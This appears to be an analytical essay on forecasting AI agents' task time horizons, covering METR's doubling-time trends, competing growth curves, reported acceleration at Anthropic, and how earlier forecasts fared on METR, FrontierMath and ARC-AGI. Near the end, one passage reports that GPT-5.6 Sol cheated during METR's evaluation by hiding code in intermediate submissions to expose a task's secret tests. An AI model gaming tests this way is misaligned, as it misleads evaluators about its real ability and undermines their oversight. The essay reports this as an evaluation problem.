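Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.6 doublings wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which implies a standard error of about 0.36 months. For the 160-hour task, the forecast wait is 16 months. Uncertainty in the doubling time adds a standard error of 1.3 months to that forecast and uncertainty in the horizon adds 4.0 months, for a combined 95% range of plus or minus about 8 months.

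A better measurement of today's horizon would therefore improve this forecast more than a better estimate of the trend. The two contribute equally to the forecast's uncertainty only at about 11 doublings, which from a 12-hour horizon means tasks of roughly 12 working years. For longer tasks, the growth rate and the assumption that it stays constant are the larger problems.

### Four curves through the same data

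Moss fitted four curves for ability over time, rather than only a straight line, to METR's version 1.1 results. In the first, ability rises by the same amount each month. The second adds a squared term, so growth accelerates. The third is a power law, which can speed up or slow down, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted left-out results about equally well. The table gives average predicted dates for one-month tasks. The last two columns use different definitions of 80% success, explained below.

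| Growth in ability | 50% success | 95% interval | 80%, typical task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The levelling curve almost never reaches one month. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exactly known.

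These dates are later than June 2027 partly because they seem to use a calendar month. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. At 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in September 2027 and a calendar month of 730 hours in mid-2028. Only the mid-2028 date is close to Moss's date for steady growth. Adjusting Moss's date to a 160-hour month gives about December 2027. The remaining gap of roughly half a year reflects the models released since, which had longer horizons than Moss's trend line predicted.

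The data help a little in choosing between the curves. The power law could have fitted slowing growth, but its best fit was accelerating. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the fit returned almost exactly the date he had initially assumed, so the data contained no information about that date. Kwa replied that METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that steady growth or a slightly accelerating power law would fit that longer record best. When Moss added the older models, the curves still scored about equally, and the older results introduced a bend that no single smooth curve fitted well.

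So the choice of curve rests mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand. For a one-month task at 50% success, that choice moves the predicted date by ten months. A forecaster who takes the levelling curve seriously should also leave some probability that the task will not fall within the forecast period.

### A typical task and a random task

An 80% chance of success can mean the chance on a typical task, one of average difficulty for its length, or the chance on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% but different horizons at 80%, because at 80% hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it.

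Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a typical task of a given length, or log-odds of 1.4. Half of the tasks of that length are easier than the typical one by 3 units of log-odds, and half are harder by 3. The model then succeeds at 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, so its chance on a random task of that length is 58%. If its chance on a typical task were 50%, it would succeed at 95% of the easier tasks and 5% of the harder ones, which still averages to 50%.

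Moss found that tasks of equal length in METR's suite vary so much that the 80% horizon for a typical task is more than ten times the horizon for a random one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported 15 minutes. Moss first concluded that METR's figures describe typical tasks and so overstate what users will experience.

Kwa, on METR's side, disputed this, arguing that METR's curve is closer to the random-task definition because the fit at any length includes every attempt at every task of that length. A model that always completes half of those tasks and never the rest produces a flatter curve. Barry agreed, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks but maintained that its method doesn't exactly match the random-task definition either.

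They still disagreed about the size of the correction. For a model that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on Moss's typical task, 42 minutes by METR's method and 5 minutes on Moss's random task. Barry had built a similar statistical model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry explained that Moss had measured how much difficulty varies on a set that included tasks whose human times are only estimates. Errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty and shorten the random-task horizon. The problem is worst for long tasks, because only about 5 of the 30 longest had measured times.

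Barry's explanation is plausible, and METR's published 80% horizon is a reasonable middle value. A forecaster who uses it should not apply a further correction for random tasks. The dispute does show how uncertain any date for 80% success is, since 5 minutes and twice 42 minutes are about four doublings apart, or 15 months at the current pace. Moss expected the choice of definition to move dates by no more than about a year. That roughly holds for the accelerating curves, but under steady growth the dates move by 20 months.

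### Whether growth has been steady

All of these dates depend on the third claim in the interchangeability assumption, that ability rises at a steady rate. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested that claim on four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

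On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line for all models predicted best. One possible reason is that WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

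If progress follows two straight lines, a slow one and then a faster one, a forecaster can drop the older data and extend the second line. But if progress is continuously accelerating, the second line will soon underestimate it. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and a test of predictions six months ahead has little power to tell them apart.

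METR's doubling times have kept falling. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow that year or the next, because developers had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending on compute, and they can't continue once it takes up a sizable share of the total. The fitted trend had not slowed by November, though a trend fitted over several years is slow to show a change.

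#### A faster pace inside Anthropic

More direct evidence of acceleration came in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an investigation in which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

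The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

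METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The shape of the change is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published scores and found that they also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not this combination. The distinction matters for a forecast because a jump from a larger model family raises the current level but does not imply another jump next year.

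It is safer to start from the 135-day doubling time for 2025 than to halve METR's 3.6-month doubling time, which already includes models from 2026 and would therefore count part of the acceleration twice. Dividing 135 days by 1.9 gives 71 days, or 2.3 months, and dividing by the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 3.2 months. The two doublings to 160 hours would then take 4.7 or 6.3 months, instead of the 7.2 months implied by METR's doubling time. The conversion assumes that the index still rises in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon.

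#### Whether the acceleration will compound

If AI is speeding up AI research, better models should speed it up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster AI must already be making researchers' work. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up in labour to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

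The squaring comes from assuming that labour counts for a half. If it counted for a third, the requirement would be a cube, or 8 to 27 times. Cotra treats the whole calculation as very uncertain. Better models make researchers faster, but each new idea takes more work to find, and the first effect must continue to outweigh the second for progress to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

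A second argument for acceleration applies even if AI does no research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes a common view that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If so, each doubling of the horizon would require less new ability than the one before.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, builds this idea into its forecasting model as a single parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor. It sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the previous one. At 1, every doubling is equally hard and growth is exponential. Below 1, doublings get easier. In the simplest case, where research continues at a constant pace and each doubling takes r times as long as the last, the time for n doublings is

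wait = first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and r is below 1, the total time for all the doublings never exceeds the first doubling time ÷ (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and r = 0.9, that date is three years away. The table shows the wait in months, starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and assuming the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

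| Each doubling takes | 160 hours at 50% | 160 hours at 80% | 125 working years at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 6.8 | 13 | 26 |
| the same time | 7.2 | 16 | 45 |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.6 | 18 | 84 |

The parameter hardly matters for the 160-hour task. For 125 years of work, the length that Moss associates with an AI able to automate programming in the project's model, it changes the wait from about two years to seven. In that model, changing the parameter alone can move the arrival of such an AI from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating its value. A forecast can leave it at 1 if the task is a few doublings away, but a forecast for a task a dozen doublings away depends mostly on the value chosen.

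### A range for the 160-hour task

Reasonable values for the inputs are a 50% horizon of 20 to 80 hours, a doubling time of 2.3 to 4.4 months, and a 50% horizon four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. With the most favourable values, the best models would complete half of the 160-hour tasks after 2.3 months, by the end of January 2027, and 80% of them by June 2027. The least favourable values move those dates to December 2027 and March 2029. Either extreme would require the inputs to all be wrong in the same direction, so June 2027 for 50% and spring 2028 for 80% remain sensible central estimates.

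The range applies to tasks like METR's, measured by how long contractors like METR's would take. People who know the code finish the same work 5 to 18 times faster, so a job that takes an experienced employee 160 hours would take a contractor 800 to 2,880 hours. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings and moves the 50% date to between March and September 2028.

### Beyond the longest tasks measured

For tasks longer than the 30 hours that METR's version 1.1 reached, a forecaster also has to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate with the time a human needs. The November update added longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. If the estimates were consistently double the true lengths, the date would be one doubling time later.

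A month's work also tends to differ in kind from a day's work. Much of it splits into independent pieces, which METR would count as separate short tasks, and the rest usually involves colleagues and feedback from a manager, which METR's tasks leave out. Suppose a 160-hour job consists of forty separate four-hour tasks. With a fivefold gap, Astra would complete each with a probability of about 88%. If a person checks every piece and has the failures redone, the job may already be within reach. If all forty must be right the first time and failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.6%, compared with 23% for a single 160-hour task. AI can therefore master two jobs of the same length years apart.

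Data from real work give even later dates. Naam takes a 12-minute horizon for 1 September 2026 from OpenAI's internal data, and a 160-hour task is 9.6 doublings above that. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 80% success on the task in about July 2029, a year or more after the dates from METR's tasks. The date would be later if the internal horizon keeps growing more slowly than METR's.

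### Reasoning from what makes tasks hard

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the best way to predict the pace of progress on tasks at which models already have some minimal competence, but the wrong method for tasks that AI cannot yet do. For those, Erdil would reason from what makes a task hard for a machine, such as how much computation the brain uses for it, how much training data exists and how difficult it is to tell success from failure.

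Erdil's case rests on past forecasts that assumed AI would keep working as it did at the time. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks if a programmer could write out the rules. Neural networks then learned tasks whose rules nobody could write out. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions, shortly before models began to generate text and images. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do listed neither programming nor mathematics.

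The alternative starts from the brain, which shows what resources are enough for human-level intelligence. Erdil puts them at 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, 10²⁴ operations to train, a human lifetime of data, and a learning algorithm that evolution found with less than 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers already have everything except the algorithm. Humanity has used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations so far, and Erdil assumes that the total needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a 16 to 20% chance of finding it. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and arrives at a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

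That calculation depends almost entirely on the assumed spread, and it gives a probability for AI in general, not a date for a particular task. It is more useful for predicting the order in which tasks will fall. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient methods. Scientific reasoning would then come before perception and movement, which is consistent with AI's long horizons for mathematics and short ones for operating a computer by sight.

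Only part of the objection applies to the time-horizon method. Erdil's example of bad extrapolation is a straight line through benchmark scores near zero, which can put success decades away. A success curve in log-odds avoids this error because it uses progress on easier tasks to estimate when models will succeed at harder ones. The 160-hour software tasks also pass Erdil's own test, since the fitted curve predicts at least some success on them for current models. The objection applies in full to work such as designing useful evaluations, for which there is no horizon to put into the formula. For such work, a forecaster has to start from the reasons the models fail.

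## How forecasts of this kind have turned out

Several forecasts that trade task difficulty against model generation are now old enough to check. The best known is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025). It predicted that if the trend since 2019 continued for another two to four years, to between March 2027 and March 2029, AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. GPT-6 Astra, with a time horizon of about a working week, came out in September 2026, six months before the start of that range. The paper's central estimate for month-long tasks was mid-2029.

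The table lists this forecast and others by date. Horizons are at 50% success unless stated otherwise. The last column gives the most likely reason for a miss. "Growth" means that ability did not rise at the assumed rate.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome so far | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Time horizons since 2019 | Week-long tasks in 2027–2029, month-long tasks in mid-2029 | About a working week by September 2026 | Growth (faster) |
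| METR, March 2025 | Time horizons from 2024–25 only | Month-long tasks about 2.5 years sooner, near the start of 2027 | Not due; mid-2027 now looks likely | – |
| ryan_greenblatt, early 2025 | Judgement about larger training runs | 8 hours plausible by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | Growth (slower) |
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | Release date, then Elo rating, then score | 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | 81% | Unclear |
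| AI 2027, April 2025 | Accelerating time horizons | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | About 1 h 6 min | Growth (slower) |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 170-day doublings | Two weeks around the start of 2028 | About a working week by September 2026 | Growth (faster) |
| Ho and colleagues, late 2025 | Item response theory | 17 weeks in October 2028 | Not due; slightly ahead | – |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizons and judgement | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Growth (faster) |
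| Cotra, March 2026 | Judgement | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Not due |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Item response theory | Index of 168 on 12 November, 90% interval 164–174 | 174 | None |

Most of the clear misses came from misjudging the growth rate. Forecasts made in early 2025 for that year tended to be too high, while those made between August 2025 and January 2026 were too low.

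### Old trends and recent trends

At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought that more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short. In response, ryan_greenblatt lowered the estimated probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. For the new forecast, ryan_greenblatt assumed a doubling time of 170 days, slower than the 135 days measured in 2025, because a single jump with the release of o3 could explain the faster pace.

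Progress then sped up. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 40 hours, which is 4.1 doublings in roughly 13 months, or one about every 97 days. The August post had given a probability of about 25% to 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which it calculated would require almost the same pace, a doubling every 96 days.

Cotra made a similar adjustment in January 2026. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, it completed 14 at least once but only four reliably. In March, Cotra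 concluded that the median was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra's January forecast would have been better if it had extended the 2025 trend. At one doubling every 135 days, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes grows to 38 hours by the end of 2026, close to Astra's figure. Extending the past year's trend would have helped only a little a year earlier. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. That horizon would have grown to about 1 hour 38 minutes by GPT-5's release at the doubling time of about 185 days that ryan_greenblatt gives for 2024, compared with 1 hour 28 minutes at the long-run pace of 210 days. Both are well short of GPT-5's actual horizon. For month-long tasks, METR's fit to 2024 and 2025 alone looks much closer than its fit to the whole record.

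For forecasts of a year or two, the recent trend has been the better guide, even though a doubling time estimated from a few models is noisy. These cases all come from one period in which progress was speeding up, and forecasts based on the recent trend would do badly if progress slowed suddenly.

The outcomes are also uncertain because, as Faisal notes, most of the human completion times in METR's new suite are estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, and Cotra's January median would look slightly too high for September instead of much too low.

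### Forecasts from benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 (85% elsewhere in the paper). Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the highest score a leading developer published that year. The forecast was slightly too high, although the researchers had warned that it might be too low.

The miss looks small when converted into time. A commenter on tdo's posts gives best scores of about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. From April to November, the log-odds of the best score rose by about 0.11 a month. At that pace, the best score would have reached 87% about four months after Opus 4.5, so the forecast was roughly three months early. The AI 2027 scenario forecast 85% by the end of August 2025, which was about six months early at the same pace. Neither miss clearly refutes any one of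 the three claims, because ability may have grown more slowly than expected, or faulty problems may have held scores down near the top of the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% for models with little help from the surrounding software. This forecast is for their own simple set-up, which stops a model after 50 messages, so only new runs in the same set-up could test it.

The forecast by Ho and colleagues isn't due until October 2028, but their line can be checked before then. It passes through a capability of about 3.25 in September 2026, which their formula converts to a time horizon of 28 hours. Astra's figure is about 40 hours, which is half a doubling higher and puts it about two months ahead of the forecast.

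A second check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, the two are 0.68 or 0.84 units apart, depending on which version of Sonnet one uses. The predicted growth of 0.55 units a year therefore equals 13 to 16 index points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the best model should have scored between 166 and 170 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which put it three to seven months ahead of the forecast.

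So far this is one of the better forecasts in the table. Its fit left out the sparse data from before 2023, so it started from the faster progress of recent years. However, most of the forecast period is still to come, and the last part covers tasks much longer than any METR has timed.

### Whether difficulty tiers fall in order

A forecaster could be wrong about the growth rate and still be right about which tasks models will complete first. On METR's tasks, models have largely succeeded at shorter tasks before longer ones. In March 2025, METR found that the best models completed almost all tasks that took people under 4 minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours. Within a year, models were completing more of the longer tasks, as the results for Opus 4.6 show.

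FrontierMath provides a test that doesn't depend on human time, because mathematicians sorted its problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate to early research problems, and Tier 4 contains harder research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. OpenAI's launch announcements give scores for three later models on both Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4. The log-odds are in brackets.

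| Model | Release | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 31% (−0.8) | 13% (−1.9) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 40% (−0.4) | 15% (−1.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 48% (−0.1) | 27% (−1.0) |

In just under four months, the log-odds rose by about 0.7 on the lower tiers and 0.9 on Tier 4. Tier 4 had only 48 problems, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The results are consistent with a parallel shift, in which the log-odds rise by the same amount on both sets.

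A forecaster who applied the lower tiers' pace of about 0.19 a month to Tier 4 in March 2026 would have predicted scores of 50% in August 2026, 88% in mid-2027 and 98% in spring 2028. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 87.8%, according to a comparison of leading models by the software company Vellum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The forecast would have had the tiers in the right order but put the 98% score on Tier 4 more than a year too late.

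From March to June, the best of these scores rose by about 1.0 in log-odds per month, five times the forecast pace. Part of the jump comes from a revision of Tier 4, which applies to the last two scores. Those scores match 36 and 40 correct answers out of 41, which suggests that the revision removed seven problems. If GPT-5.4 had solved none of those seven, its 13 correct answers would have given it 32% on the new version instead of 27%. That difference equals only about one month of progress at the earlier pace, so faster growth is the more likely explanation. However, Fable 5 came from a different developer and might have been unusually good at Tier 4 for its score on the lower tiers.

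Different models don't solve individual problems in the same order. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 problems (13%), but not the same six. Together they solved eight (17%). Both runs solved one problem that no other model had solved. A forecast for a single problem can't average over such differences the way a forecast for a whole tier does.

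OpenAI's access to some of the problems is another possible complication. The company funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems and three of those OpenAI had, so its results don't suggest that access helped.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a harder test because their designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI models. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in May 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1%.

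Knowing how long the games take humans would not have helped predict that result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, reports that its human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. In March 2026, METR's success curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implied about a 93% chance of completing a software task that takes humans ten minutes. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how few moves a player needs, so they can understate how often a model finishes a game. Even so, models scored almost nothing on games that the software curve would have suggested they could nearly always finish.

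A forecaster who then used the score itself would have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. On Opus 4.6's curve, a 1% chance of success corresponds to a software task that takes a person about 12 working years. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, they would need 44 months to reach a 50% chance on a task that long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% after six months, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November.

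Those are the scores in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize also tested the models in a set-up adapted to each provider's software. For OpenAI's models, this set-up preserves hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in it, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

Scores on these benchmarks also rose much faster than success on METR's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the log-odds of the best score had risen by an average of 0.37 a month since o3. At that rate, a score takes seven to eight months to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, the log-odds rose by at least 0.68 a month, so the same increase would take at most about four months, compared with about 18 months for METR's tasks.

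One explanation for the speed is that most of the games depend on the same missing skill. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to solve the games. ARC Prize found instead that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. If gaining one skill takes a model from failing most games to solving most of them, the score can jump within a single generation, and slow progress on other tasks gives little warning of the jump.

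Whether ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 is harder for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on the set-up. The model scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scores 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with the adapted one. The games and the model are the same in both cases, so the difficulty scale has to include the set-up as well as the task.

### How test conditions change the outcome

Changing the set-up can affect a score more than moving to a new model generation. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the adapted one, a difference of 3.7 in log-odds. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up added only 0.3 in log-odds.

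Reasoning effort matters too. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
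| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

A forecast of 50% by September 2026 would have been right at high effort and wrong at medium effort. A spending limit would not have resolved this by ruling out the best score, because in the standard set-up that score also cost the least. The model also did better with no reasoning than with a little, so more reasoning does not always help.

Cheating can make a model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Metavert puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable.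 The first is below the 20th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and the other two are above the 80th, so the forecast could look too high or too low depending on how cheating is counted.

METR also doesn't test every model. It warns readers on its results page not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and as of the May 2026 update the page had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. So a forecast about "the best model" is scored against the best model METR has measured.

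The error in a forecast also depends on whether companies' unreleased models count. The AI 2027 curve reached a four-hour horizon at 80% success at the end of 2025, when the best public model, GPT-5.2, was at 66 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours in April 2026, but Metavert reports that METR thought companies' internal models were probably already at three to four hours in February and March. The forecast was therefore several months too early for public models, but perhaps only two or three months too early for internal ones.

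### Forecasts too vague to score

Critics have judged AI 2027 very differently depending on which of its predictions they chose. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's posts pointed out that both SWE-bench scores and time horizons were behind its schedule. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that AI was speeding up research several months earlier than in the scenario. Later that month, Naam calculated that the scenario's horizons at 80% success were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as those in Google's. All three assessments can be right, because benchmark scores, research speed and success at everyday work are different outcomes.

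Many other forecasts lack the details needed to score them. METR's March 2025 post doesn't define "a wide range" of week-long tasks. ryan_greenblatt wrote that an 8-hour horizon had seemed plausible by August 2025 but gave no probability for it, so the miss is weak evidence about whether the original belief was reasonable. Pimpale and colleagues gave an interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench, but it is nearly eight years wide, so almost any result would fit.

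Two of the forecasts in the table are much easier to score. Cotra's January forecast specifies METR's software tasks, a 50% success rate, a date and a range of outcomes. Epoch AI's specifies an index, a day and a 90% interval. The latest results, about 40 hours for Cotra's forecast and 174 points for Epoch AI's, are at the very top of their ranges. That fits with faster growth than either forecaster expected, but two results are too few to tell whether such ranges are generally too narrow.
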